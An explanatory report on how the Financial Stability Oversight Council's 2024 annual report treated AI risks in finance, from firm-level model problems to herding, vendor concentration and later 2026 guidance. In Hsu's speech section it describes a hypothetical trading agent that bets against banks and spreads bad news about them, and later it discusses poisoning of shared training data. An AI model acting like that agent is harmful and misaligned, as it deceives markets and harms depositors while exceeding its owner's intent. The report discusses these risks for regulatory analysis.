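# The Financial Stability Oversight Council's 2024 Annual Report on Artificial Intelligence

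## What is the Financial Stability Oversight Council, and how did it come to examine AI?

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings together the main US financial regulators to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. Congress created it in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and required it to report to Congress every year. In December 2023, the Council's annual report listed the use of artificial intelligence in financial services as a vulnerability in the system for the first time. The Council returned to the subject in the annual report it approved on 6 December 2024.

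### Members, purposes and the annual report

The Council has fifteen members, ten of whom vote. According to FSOC's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), the Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, and the heads of eight federal agencies also vote. Four of those agencies oversee banks and credit unions: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulate securities and derivatives markets. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau protects borrowers and account holders, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency supervises the government-backed companies behind much of the mortgage market. The tenth voting member is an insurance expert whom the President appoints, with the Senate's consent, for six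 years. Five members advise without voting: the directors of the Treasury's Office of Financial Research and Federal Insurance Office, and three state officials, one each for insurance, banking and securities.

The council brings financial regulators together because American law divides regulation by type of firm and market, but financial problems can spread across those divisions. At the December 2024 meeting, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that new risks may arise in gaps between the agencies' authorities, according to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025).

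Dodd-Frank gives the Council three purposes. The first is to identify risks to US financial stability, whether they come from large, interconnected financial companies or from outside the financial marketplace. The second is to promote market discipline by ending the expectation among shareholders, creditors and trading partners that the government will rescue them. The third is to respond to emerging threats. The Council's powers are fairly limited. It can coordinate the agencies and make recommendations to them. It can also designate a company that is not a bank, which places that company under Federal Reserve supervision, or designate a piece of market infrastructure as systemically important. The member agencies continue to write ordinary rules.

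The statute also fixes what goes into the annual report:

- the Council's own activities;
- significant market and regulatory developments, with an assessment of what they mean for stability;
- potential emerging threats;
- any designations, and the reasons for them;
- any formal recommendations to regulators under section 119 of the Act, and their results;
- recommendations to strengthen US markets, promote market discipline and maintain investor confidence.

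AI falls mainly under the emerging threats and the closing recommendations.

### Stability, vulnerability and what counts as AI

The Council uses "financial stability" to mean the financial system's resilience to events that could impair its ability to support economic activity, for instance by processing payments or channelling credit. A vulnerability is a weakness that could spread or amplify a shock, whether or not anyone expects one. The Council called AI a vulnerability, but this was not a legal designation and placed no company under new supervision.

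The safety of a single firm is distinct from the stability of the financial system, but a problem with the first can become a problem with the second, as the bank failures of spring 2023 showed. FSOC's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) attributed the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank to poor risk management and a heavy reliance on uninsured deposits, which are faults of particular firms. But depositors withdrew more than 20 percent of their money in a day, other regional banks with similar business models began losing deposits too, and the authorities stepped in to stop the contagion. The same distinction applies to AI. A bank that loses money because its own fraud-detection model is wrong has a safety problem. The Council's wider concern begins when the error, or the reaction to it, affects other firms.

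In 2024 the Council adopted the definition of AI in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which came from a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. Under the statute, such a system uses inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turns those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to produce options for information or action. A lender's system that learns from past loans which applicants tend to default, and then scores new applicants, fits each part of this definition.

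In 2023, the Council described AI more loosely, writing that definitions generally involve machines doing things that people previously thought required human intelligence. It conceded that some decades-old regression techniques could arguably qualify. The statutory wording is more exact but hardly narrower, since a regression fitted by computer to predict defaults would arguably still qualify. FSOC's 2024 report acknowledges that the financial sector has no agreed definition of AI, and adds that understanding the risks generally requires knowing the details of the particular application.

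Generative AI creates new content, such as text, images or software code. According to FSOC's 2023 report, it does this by finding patterns in large sets of data and using them to produce the content. Much of the AI already used in finance is an older, predictive kind, but generative AI made the subject urgent in 2023.

### From the 2023 report to the June 2024 conference

In June 2023, Michael Hsu, a Council member and then acting head of the OCC, warned about AI's unpredictability and about biased lending, fraud and misinformation, as Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Gets Fresh Warning on Perils of AI* (2023) reported. On 14 December 2023, the Council unanimously approved its annual report, and U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Releases 2023 Annual Report* (2023) announced that the Council had identified AI as a vulnerability "for the first time". Gary Gensler, then chair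 of the SEC, told the meeting that AI posed problems of "explainability, bias and accuracy", according to CBS News (2023). Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who chaired the Council, signalled that regulators would make AI a top priority in 2024, Fortune (2023) reported.

The first publication of 2024 came from the Treasury, which released a study on 27 March of cybersecurity risks specific to AI in financial services. The executive order had required the study, according to U.S. Treasury's *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report on Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity* (2024). Carlson (2024) reported that the 51-page document was based on 42 in-depth interviews with people at financial institutions, technology companies, anti-fraud and anti-money-laundering firms and industry associations. It covered current uses, best practices and challenges. Interviews are a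 good way to learn what practitioners do and fear, but they cannot measure how often AI systems fail or how much money is at stake. The Council later used the study in its own account of cyber risk.

The Council then hosted a conference on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, on 6 and 7 June 2024. The first day was at the Treasury and the second at Brookings. Sandra Lee, the Treasury official who ran the Council's staff, said in *Remarks by Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Financial Stability Oversight Council* that the conference was an outgrowth of the 2023 finding and that the Council had not held such an event in almost a decade. Participants came from more than 75 organisations. U.S. Treasury's *FSOC and the Brookings Institution Host a Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists technology companies, financial firms and civil society groups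 among them, along with staff of the member agencies.

In her keynote, *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, Yellen (2024) said that finance had used AI in a broad sense for years, in forecasting, portfolio management, fraud detection and customer support. She then described vulnerabilities of the kind covered by the Council's general framework for analysing risk, published in November 2023: opaque models, weak risk management, many firms relying on the same data and models, and a small number of suppliers. She argued that regulators were "not starting from scratch", because existing guidance on models and outside vendors already addressed some of these risks. Since the technology was moving so fast, she suggested scenario analysis, in which regulators and firms work through possible futures to find weaknesses before they cause problems.

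In his speech *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, Hsu (2024) separated the dangers of AI as a tool from those of AI as a weapon. With tools, the danger is that competition pushes firms to adopt AI faster than they build controls, as he said had happened with derivatives before 2008 and with crypto before its crash in 2022. He expected AI to move from input to co-pilot to agent, much as computers in electronic trading first supplied information to traders, then assisted them, and finally traded on their own under programmed instructions. He expected the harm from weak controls to rise steeply at each step, and he wanted banks to set "gates" in advance, where development would pause until the controls were ready. As a weapon, AI helps people commit fraud, attack computer systems and spread disinformation. Hsu also imagined a case that fits both categories, in which an agent told to maximise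 stock returns learns that bank runs precede crashes, bets against several banks and spreads bad news about them.

Hsu's most distinctive argument was that AI companies should share responsibility for their models' errors with the businesses that use them. A Canadian tribunal had held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about refunds. Hsu found the ruling intuitive but thought that holding only the business responsible was a poor general arrangement, because the company that runs the underlying language model is far better placed to fix such errors. He pointed to cloud computing, where provider and customer divide the security work according to the service purchased. American Banker's *Hsu says banks and AI companies should share responsibility for model errors* (2024) reports his suggestion that the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards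 and Technology, might work out the details. The Council did not adopt the idea in the AI section of its December report.

At the conference summarized in Brookings' *AI and financial stability* (2024), other speakers disagreed about how much regulation AI needs. Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance wanted substantial testing before any system was released. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, said the right rule for some high-stakes uses might be to prohibit AI. She also warned that firms relying on the same data and the same few algorithms would act the same way at the same time. Terah Lyons of JPMorgan Chase asked instead for clearer guidance on responsible use. Fabio Natalucci of the International Monetary Fund raised what is probably the most useful question for a stability regulator, whether AI merely speeds up mechanisms that economists already understand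 or calls for new models of risk. Aaron Klein of Brookings asked whether AI used by regulators would have noticed in January 2007 how shaky the financial system was.

FSOC's 2024 report includes little of this argument. It records only that many participants saw a need to balance the benefits of innovation with "proportionate risk management", a position that both Rice and Lyons could have accepted.

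### The request for information and the working group

In her keynote, Yellen announced a formal request for information, in which the Treasury asked financial institutions, consumers, advocates, academics and others to comment on the uses, opportunities and risks of AI in finance. The request went well beyond the cybersecurity questions of the March study. Yellen also announced a roundtable on AI and insurance.

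The Council's Systemic Risk Committee, a forum for staff of all the member agencies, set up an AI working group after the 2023 report. According to FSOC's 2024 report, the group was to follow developments in AI and understand whether oversight was keeping up. It examined ways that important uses of AI might threaten financial stability, partly through a "scenario-based exploratory discussion", the kind of exercise Yellen had recommended in June. The Council published neither the scenarios nor any findings from them in its annual report, so outside readers cannot tell what the regulators tested or what worried them.

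### The vote of 6 December 2024

The Council spent most of its December meeting in a closed session of about an hour and forty minutes, where members heard presentations on hedge funds, life insurers and nonbank mortgage companies. In a public session of about fifty minutes, they considered the annual report and approved it unanimously.

AI came up in passing. Yellen said that AI, like digital assets, brings efficiencies along with financial, cyber and vendor risks, and she mentioned the Council's call for more expertise across the agencies. Lee described the year's work on AI and the conference. Hsu listed AI among emerging risks, and Adrienne Harris, New York's financial regulator and a nonvoting member, named it as a focus for the states. Only Gensler made an argument about it. In the text of his remarks, *SEC Chair Gensler Speaks Before the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2024),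 he said policymakers would need to assess the systemic risk of potentially thousands of financial firms relying on one or a few base models or data providers. A base model is a general-purpose AI model on which other companies build their own products.

FSOC's minutes show no comment on AI from the other seven voting members. The Federal Reserve economist who presented the report's 14 vulnerabilities named five that Yellen had already covered and then went through eight more, leaving out AI. The omission looks accidental, since Yellen had just spoken about AI, but nobody in the recorded discussion corrected it.

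### AI's place in the report

The 14 areas fall into three groups: financial risks, financial institutions, and a mixed group covering market structure, operations and technology. AI is in the mixed group, along with the Treasury market, cybersecurity and third-party service providers. The Council's four stated priorities for 2024 were nonbank finance, the resilience of the Treasury market, climate-related financial risk and digital assets. It listed its AI work below these, among the year's "specific efforts".

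The Council's four priorities are hard to reconcile with Yellen's signal of December 2023 and her remark at the conference that AI had moved "toward the top" of the Council's agenda. Lee named the same four subjects in June 2024 when she described the Council's work of the past few years. The priorities therefore probably reflect programmes that were running before AI reached the agenda, which may partly explain the mismatch. The officials who backed them were also about to leave office, and ABA Banking Journal (2024) observed on the day of the report's release that the priorities would likely change under the incoming Trump administration.

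The AI section is on pages 83 to 86 of the roughly 140-page report. At roughly 1,700 words, it is about a fifth longer than the 2023 section, which had about 1,425 words on pages 91 to 93. The Council had used much of the 2023 section to explain what AI is and how it can go wrong inside a firm, and in 2024 it gave more space to cyberattacks and to how problems could spread between firms.

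## What did the 2024 report say could go wrong when a financial firm uses AI?

The AI section of FSOC's 2024 report starts with five "key risk factors" within individual firms: explainability, data, assessing performance, third-party risks and model biases. The Council wrote that these could endanger firms' soundness, investor protection and market integrity, and so eventually financial stability. It described each factor in one to three sentences and gave no example cases.

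The Council presented all five as risks it had already highlighted in 2023. That is accurate for four of them, but the AI section of its 2023 report mentioned outside vendors only briefly, mostly in connection with protecting data.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2024), published that month, covers the same problems more fully. It summarises 103 comment letters answering the Treasury's request for information. Like the interviews behind the March study, the letters record people's worries rather than failure rates.

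### Explainability

Explainability is how well people can tell why an AI system produced a particular output from its input. A traditional credit scorecard adds up points for a few known factors, so a loan officer can see which one led to a rejection. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of variables in ways nobody specified, leaving the officer with a score but no clear reason for it. The Council wrote that such "black boxes" increase uncertainty about whether a system is suitable and reliable.

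This is also a legal problem, because US lenders generally have to tell applicants why they were rejected. According to the Treasury's December report, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 not to use a black-box model if they could not give specific and accurate reasons for a denial. A bank could therefore break the rules even if its model's predictions were correct. Some commenters wanted vendors to give financial firms access to their models and unpublished impact assessments. Others replied that too much disclosure could expose trade secrets and personal data, or help attackers.

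The Council covered this more fully in 2023. It warned that an opaque system might hide biased or inaccurate results, noted that techniques for explaining models have their own strengths and weaknesses, and said that the firms using AI were responsible for dealing with the problem. The 2024 section omits the techniques and the statement about responsibility.

### Data and performance

The 2023 report also explains better why data matter so much. In traditional modelling, an analyst usually chooses the variables before analysing the data. With AI, the data do more to determine the form of the model, so a fault in the data can become a fault in the model. Suppose a lender adds rent records to its credit model, and one supplier wrongly records a missed payment whenever a tenant changes landlord. The model learns that people who move are bad risks and marks down everyone who has moved recently,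 including applicants whose own records are correct.

In 2024 the Council shortened this to a remark that AI often uses more data, which is also more varied and less structured, making it harder to manage. It added a warning about training systems on "fake" data.

Even with good data, a model may fail when it is used on people or in conditions unlike those in its training data. For example, a lender might train a credit model on salaried employees during years of low unemployment, then use it to lend $100 million to gig workers. Suppose the model predicts that 2 percent of the money will go into default, but 6 percent does. If the lender recovers half of what defaults, it loses $3 million instead of the expected $1 million. The model may have passed its tests easily because the test borrowers were salaried too.

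In 2023 the Council named overfitting as one cause of such failures. An overfitted model follows its training data so closely that it learns random quirks as well as real patterns. In 2024 the Council wrote instead about robustness, the ability to operate under a variety of circumstances. The broader term is probably more useful here, since the lender's model could have failed without being overfitted, because its training data included no gig workers.

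The Council also said in both years that some outputs are hard to evaluate. A bank can eventually compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but a summary of a long loan agreement has no single correct answer, so someone who understands the agreement has to check the summary.

### Outside vendors

Many firms buy their AI, and the Council wrote in 2024 that they need to examine a product before buying it and keep monitoring it afterwards. For example, a credit union that licenses a fraud-screening model sees the model's scores but may not see its training data. If the vendor retrains the model mainly on purchases in large cities, the model may start to flag ordinary purchases by rural members. The credit union might not learn of the change until members report that their cards no longer work.

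Commenters told the Treasury that vendors may not provide the information needed to assess a model, and that smaller firms may lack the bargaining power to change a contract. Switching to another vendor can be expensive. With open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, the developer may have tested the code for one purpose while the financial firm uses it for another.

Several commenters favoured simple disclosures modelled on nutrition labels, an idea the Treasury had committed to exploring in its March 2024 study of AI and cybersecurity. Others suggested that regulators certify AI products. One commenter objected that a licensing requirement could leave the market with even fewer suppliers.

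### Bias

A model that learns from past lending decisions can reproduce the prejudice in them. Removing race from the data may not help much if the model can infer it from an applicant's address, particularly in cities where banks once refused to lend in Black neighbourhoods. The Council's 2024 report has a single sentence on discrimination, explainability and fair-lending law. In 2023 the Council had explained that AI without proper design, testing and controls could produce unequal outcomes and directly harm consumers, and that existing rules against discrimination applied to AI as to other tools.

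AI might also make lending fairer. Commenters told the Treasury that models using rent, bill payments or cash flow could help people with no credit history, although one doubted that non-financial data would predict much. Testing for bias is difficult because not all lenders collect demographic data on applicants.

Outside lending, the Treasury cited a commenter who said that imprecise models for detecting suspicious activity had led banks to wrongly close more accounts, with no appeal process and no requirement to return frozen money promptly. The Treasury gave no figures for this.

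### Model risk and its supervision

Bank supervisors already called much of this "model risk", meaning the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The Council listed "cyber and model risks" among the dangers of AI in 2023, but the phrase "model risk" does not appear in the 2024 AI section. Most of the substance still appears under the five headings, but without the phrase, readers lose a pointer to the main guidance that banks were using to manage such problems.

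The OCC and the Federal Reserve jointly issued that guidance in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. It covered how banks develop models, validate them and govern their use. Validation includes checking that a model's design makes sense, which is difficult with a black box. It also includes comparing the model's predictions with what happened, which would eventually expose the lender's error with gig workers. The guidance applied only to banking organisations, and some commenters wanted Congress or regulators to extend it to other financial firms.

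On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore still covers a bank's machine-learning credit score, but not a customer-service assistant built on a large language model (generative AI that produces text).

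The agencies expect the new text to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC wrote that failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* points out that examiners can still criticise a bank when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of law.

The guidance's exclusion of generative AI is awkward because banks were adopting these newest systems at the time. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May 2026 that she expected banks' other risk-management and governance practices to support the use of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that bankers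 would have to sort out many of the difficulties themselves. The agencies had promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

By June 2026, supervisors were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is mostly a new label, taken from an executive order of autumn 2026. It covers the technologies in the statutory definition of AI that the Council used in 2024, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

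The OCC (2026) says that the April principles still apply to older kinds of AI and that its new framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems. The framework's sixteen components include data, vendors, testing and extensions of model risk management, so it covers much of the Council's list. The OCC also makes a suggestion that is not on that list, which is to classify a system by the consequences of failure, the authority it has been given and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can initiate payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The Council's 2024 AI section does not mention agents, although Hsu had predicted the move towards them at the Council's own conference that June.

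The OCC's framework is guidance for examiners and sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It covers only banks the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own examination questions and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI out of their guidance.

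### Generative AI and its adoption

The Council's 2024 report explains generative AI in less detail than its 2023 report did. In 2023 the Council described "hallucinations", which are convincing but false statements, and warned that it might take an expert to spot them. It added that a system may answer the same question differently at different times, that users may not know which sources it used, and that a firm may know little about the training data and have little control over it. An analyst who asks such a system about a company's debts could get a fluent answer with an invented figure, and a different figure the next day.

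The 2024 version is much shorter than the earlier account, but it separates two causes of error that the earlier one had left together. Fake, incorrect or irrelevant data can spoil a system's analysis, and a large language model can hallucinate even when its data have no defects. The Council added that generative AI may have consequences that nobody has yet tested or observed under some conditions. For instance, a bank might test an assistant in a calm month and learn only during a run how it answers frightened depositors.

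How much this mattered in 2024 depends on how widely firms were using generative AI. The Council's AI section gives no adoption figures and says only that the use of AI in finance "continues to increase". The Treasury's December report includes figures that commenters had taken from two industry surveys. IBM found that 78 percent of institutions were implementing generative AI for at least one purpose. The Institute of International Finance and the consultancy EY found that 86 percent of firms expected it to bring a moderate or significant increase in the number of models they used.

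IBM surveyed 600 bank executives worldwide, so its result does not measure the American financial sector, and it counted banks with only a single use. Only 8 percent were taking a more systemic, enterprise-wide approach. The other survey covered 65 firms in 2023 and recorded what they expected, not what they had done. The Treasury gave a more modest description, saying that firms were in the early stages and that some banks hesitated to let large language models deal with customers because they feared liability and embarrassment. Older kinds of AI, however, were in use in virtually every function of financial firms.

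Official descriptions of banks' AI use were still imprecise a year later. According to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025), the OCC reported in December 2025 that banks of all sizes were exploring AI and that some had deployed sophisticated models for underwriting and real-time fraud detection. The OCC did not say how many banks were in either group.

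### Fraud and cyberattacks

The 2024 report added a passage on criminals using AI. The Council's 2023 AI section had mentioned cyber risk and data security, but not deepfakes, which are synthetic images, audio or video that imitate real people. The Council now wrote that fraudsters could use deepfakes to steal an identity, invent one or get past the checks a bank uses to verify its customers. A criminal might open an account with a forged document and a generated face, then use it to move stolen money. The Council also warned that realistic false information, perhaps imitating a public figure, could move markets.

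AI can help attackers deceive staff, write malicious software, find weaknesses in computer systems and spread disinformation. The Council acknowledged that people did all these things before AI, but mainly claimed that AI may make such attacks much easier for less sophisticated criminals.

Attackers also target AI systems. The Council, drawing partly on the Treasury's March 2024 study, reported gaps in how financial institutions protect these systems. Some of the gaps exist in ordinary software too, but AI's complexity, need for data and dependence on vendors make it harder to defend. The Council called it "crucial" for firms to develop and test plans for AI failures. If attackers corrupt a bank's fraud model, for example, the bank needs another way to screen payments that day.

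The AI section cites no actual attack. The report's cybersecurity section describes a security company, KnowBe4, that unknowingly hired a North Korean operative after several interviews and background checks, but the Council did not connect the case with AI. Better support came from elsewhere in the Treasury, whose financial crimes bureau issued an alert in November 2024 about fraudsters using deepfakes against financial institutions. Commenters also told the department that generative AI could "supercharge" phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. AI helps defenders as well. The Treasury credited machine learning with speeding up the detection of cheque fraud, which led to $1 billion in recoveries.

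By 2026 bank regulators were paying more attention to AI's risks, though they still wanted banks to use it. The OCC's 7 May risk report treated AI as both a risk and an opportunity, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Recommends Banks Sharpen AI Defense Tactics* (2026). Law360 reported that the OCC was also reviewing its guidance and regulations so that any bank it supervises could take advantage of AI. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

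By then, the dispute was over whether examiners had enough power to act. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that had made it harder to formally criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled threats.

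## How could AI used by many firms threaten the whole financial system?

When one bank's credit model misjudges borrowers, the bank can often absorb the loss and other lenders can take on its customers, but few lenders are left to take them on if many make the same mistake at once. FSOC's 2024 report describes four ways in which AI might cause trouble on that scale. Firms using the same tools may make the same decisions, complexity may hide weaknesses and links between firms, bad data may reach many firms at once, and a few vendors may spread errors or outages. The Council did not estimate how likely any of these was, and it acknowledged in an endnote that other technologies can create the same dependence on common vendors, data and methods.

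### Correlated decisions and herding

Firms that rely on the same vendor, similar data or common assumptions may get similar answers from their AI. The Council's examples were credit risk assessments and trading positions. It warned that this could lead to herding, in which many firms make the same decision at the same time.

In lending, this threat could build up slowly. Suppose dozens of banks buy a model that underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants. They all lend freely until defaults rise and the vendor corrects the model, then all cut back in the same month. Sound restaurants that need to refinance are turned down by one bank after another, and some that could have survived default too.

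AI could destabilize markets within minutes. If many funds use models that respond to the same news by selling, their sales push the price down, which prompts more selling. Funds that bought with borrowed money may have to post more collateral, so they sell other assets to raise cash. The Council described this in general terms as herding that amplifies volatility and worsens funding and liquidity pressures in a crisis.

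Firms that use the same model can still make different decisions. Two funds can give it different data, instructions and risk limits, so one may buy what the other sells. These differences offer less protection when the fault is in the model itself.

AI might even reduce herding, in which traders ignore their private information and follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) used large language models as the traders in laboratory experiments that economists had first run with people. Each trader had some private, imperfect information about an asset's value and could also observe the market. The models relied mostly on their private information and made more rational decisions than people had, so AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles. But the researchers could induce the models to herd by explicitly guiding them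 to maximise profit.

These experiments are only partly reassuring, because they test whether traders copy one another. The Council is also concerned about firms that never watch each other but put the same news into the same model. Their AI traders could all sell at the same moment without following one another.

### An illustration with 100 lenders

Widespread failures are more likely when lenders share a model. In a hypothetical example, 100 lenders each use a credit model that has a 5 percent chance of badly misjudging borrowers in a given year. If the models are independent, the chance that 20 or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 10 million. If all the lenders share one model, there is a 5 percent chance that all 100 badly misjudge borrowers in the same year.

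The expected number of failures is five in both cases. An examiner who visited the lenders one at a time would find a 5 percent risk at each, and so could not tell the two cases apart.

Real markets are probably somewhere in between, with several vendors each serving a group of lenders. The table assumes that the groups are equal in size and that the models fail independently.

| Separate models | Lenders using each | Chance that 20 or more lenders fail together | Chance that all 100 fail |
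|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | About 1 in 10 million | Practically zero |
| 20 | 5 | 1.6 percent | Practically zero |
| 4 | 25 | 18.5 percent | About 1 in 160,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 5 percent | 5 percent |

Four models look worse than one by the 20-lender measure, because the failure of any one of them brings down 25 lenders, but it becomes very unlikely that all the lenders fail at once. Adding a few vendors replaces a rare total failure with more frequent partial ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the financial system copes when a quarter of its lenders are in trouble.

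The same arithmetic can test the argument that firms adapt a shared model in their own ways. Suppose all 100 lenders use one model, but each checks it against its own records and has a 90 percent chance of catching a fault. The chance that a fault affects 20 or more lenders falls from 5 percent to about 1 in 10,000. If the checks work only half the time, the chance stays at almost exactly 5 percent, because about 50 lenders still miss the fault. Local adaptation can be a strong defence, but only if the checks are good and independent. Lenders that test a model with the vendor's tools will tend to miss the same faults.

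### Complexity that hides weaknesses and links

Estimating this risk for the real financial system requires knowing how many separate models it contains. The Council warned that AI's complexity can make weaknesses or misbehaviour at firms hard to detect, and that it may be hard to tell how AI systems are interconnected or correlated. For instance, two banks might buy fraud-screening products from different companies without learning that both products run on the same base model. A fault in that model could affect both banks.

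The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and found that 46 percent had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) describes an "asymmetric understanding" in which AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to interpret the agents' decision rules even in principle. He thinks this problem is deeper than missing information. In an ordinary market, a trader who knows something others don't could explain it to them. Brunnermeier argues that an AI agent's reasons may not translate into human concepts at all, so nobody could check from outside whether its goals match its owner's.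 Market prices would become harder to interpret, and central banks would be at a disadvantage when dealing with traders.

Natalucci had asked at the Council's conference whether AI calls for new models of risk, and Brunnermeier clearly thinks it does. To prepare, he proposes creating separate markets that keep a human fallback, giving central banks simpler and more robust rules, and reducing the deliberate ambiguity in their statements.

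His argument depends on AI's decision rules being untranslatable, not just difficult to explain. Even if he is right, regulators could learn something about correlation without understanding the reasons for it, by giving many firms' systems the same thousand test cases and seeing how often the answers agree. This would catch shared mistakes on the cases tested, but not behaviour that appears only in a crisis.

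### Bad data that reaches many firms

The Council listed several dangers to data, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that an AI system learns from. Other attacks alter data elsewhere, and confidential data may leak. These problems can arise at any stage, from the collection of raw data to its final use, and can affect several firms at once. The Council noted that if a widely used outside dataset is poisoned, every institution that trains on it could be affected. A flaw in a common AI software library could also expose many organisations.

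A company could sell small firms' payment records to 40 lenders. If an attacker added false records that made a group of shell companies look like reliable payers, and the lenders retrained their models on that data, the shell companies could borrow from all 40. Even if each lender tested its model first, the model would pass if the test records came from the same dataset. The Council made a related point, writing that data used in training, or even in testing, can directly shape how a system later operates. It therefore considered securing data during development as important as securing live data.

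An honest mistake by the data company could do similar damage. Lenders have some protection if they combine the purchased records with their own or retrain their models at different times, since the first to suffer losses might alert the others.

The Council described no case in which poisoned data had harmed several financial firms through their AI. The nearest precedent in its reports involves ordinary software. Its 2023 report describes how a ransomware group exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and compromised more than 1,000 organisations, including financial institutions. Some were exposed because their vendors used the program.

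### Vendors that are hard to replace

A dominant vendor can cause harm if its product is wrong or unavailable. If the product is wrong, the Council wrote, the vendor's assumptions, limitations and errors could spread through the financial system. It thought this more likely among smaller institutions, such as community banks and credit unions, which may lack the money to investigate a vendor or the expertise to understand its methods. One credit union's mistake would have little effect nationally, but hundreds of credit unions using the same product could make the same mistake.

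In the second case, firms lose a service they need, and they can do little to limit the damage if they cannot easily replace it. The Council added that the data behind large language models may also be concentrated, which is hard to detect because the sources are not always transparent.

In the British survey, the three largest providers in each category accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms named, 44 percent of the model providers and 33 percent of the data providers. Concentration therefore appears to have been much greater in cloud computing than in models. The figures cover only Britain and count how often firms named a provider, not how much they spent or how easily they could switch.

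Concentration has benefits too. The Council acknowledged that outside providers can cut costs and improve resilience, and a big provider can probably afford better security than a small credit union. Such a provider may fail less often, but its failures affect more firms.

The harm from an outage depends largely on what firms can do without the service. On 30 January 2023, ransomware disabled software from ION, an Irish company, that brokers used to process derivatives trades. According to FSOC's 2023 report, 16 of about 60 registered futures brokers used the software, and most services stayed down until 19 February. Staff matched trades and calculated collateral by hand, with help from the clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and did not use the software. The brokers met their obligations on time and nobody defaulted. A similar outage might be worse if a firm had used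 AI to replace the people who knew how to do the work.

### Cloud computing and the CrowdStrike outage

Financial firms often run AI, including fraud-prevention tools, on computers rented from cloud companies, so banks with different AI vendors may still depend on the same data centre. In its section on third-party providers, which is separate from its AI section, the Council wrote that both regulators and firms can have "low visibility" into which providers firms share, and even into where a service physically comes from. This makes it hard to prepare for an outage or to work out quickly who is affected.

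Dependence on the cloud was already widespread. FSOC's 2023 report cites an industry survey in which 98 percent of financial organisations used some form of cloud computing and 59 percent stored or processed regulated banking information there. A Treasury study published that February had identified six challenges:

- exposure to operational incidents, including those that begin at a cloud provider;
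- too little transparency for firms to investigate and monitor providers;
- shortages of the staff and tools needed to use the cloud securely;
- the possible effect of market concentration on the sector's resilience;
- contract negotiations in which concentration affects the parties' bargaining power;
- differing rules across countries.

All six apply fairly directly to AI vendors. In May 2023 the Treasury set up a group of officials and industry leaders to work on them. One of the group's tasks was to define what the sector meant by cloud concentration risk, and it was still working on concentration when the Council approved its 2024 report.

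A failure at one supplier can disrupt many financial firms at once. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Financial firms reported problems with websites, banking apps, cash machines, trading software and payments. Many did not run the faulty software themselves but relied on a supplier that did. The Council suggested that firms reassess suppliers they had not previously considered critical, such as cybersecurity companies, and test updates before installing them.

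CrowdStrike's failure did not involve AI, and the Council's AI section mentions it only in an endnote that does not name the company. The failure is good evidence that one supplier can disrupt many financial firms in a day, but weaker evidence about faulty AI models, because people notice a crashed computer at once, while a model that misprices loans may go unnoticed for months.

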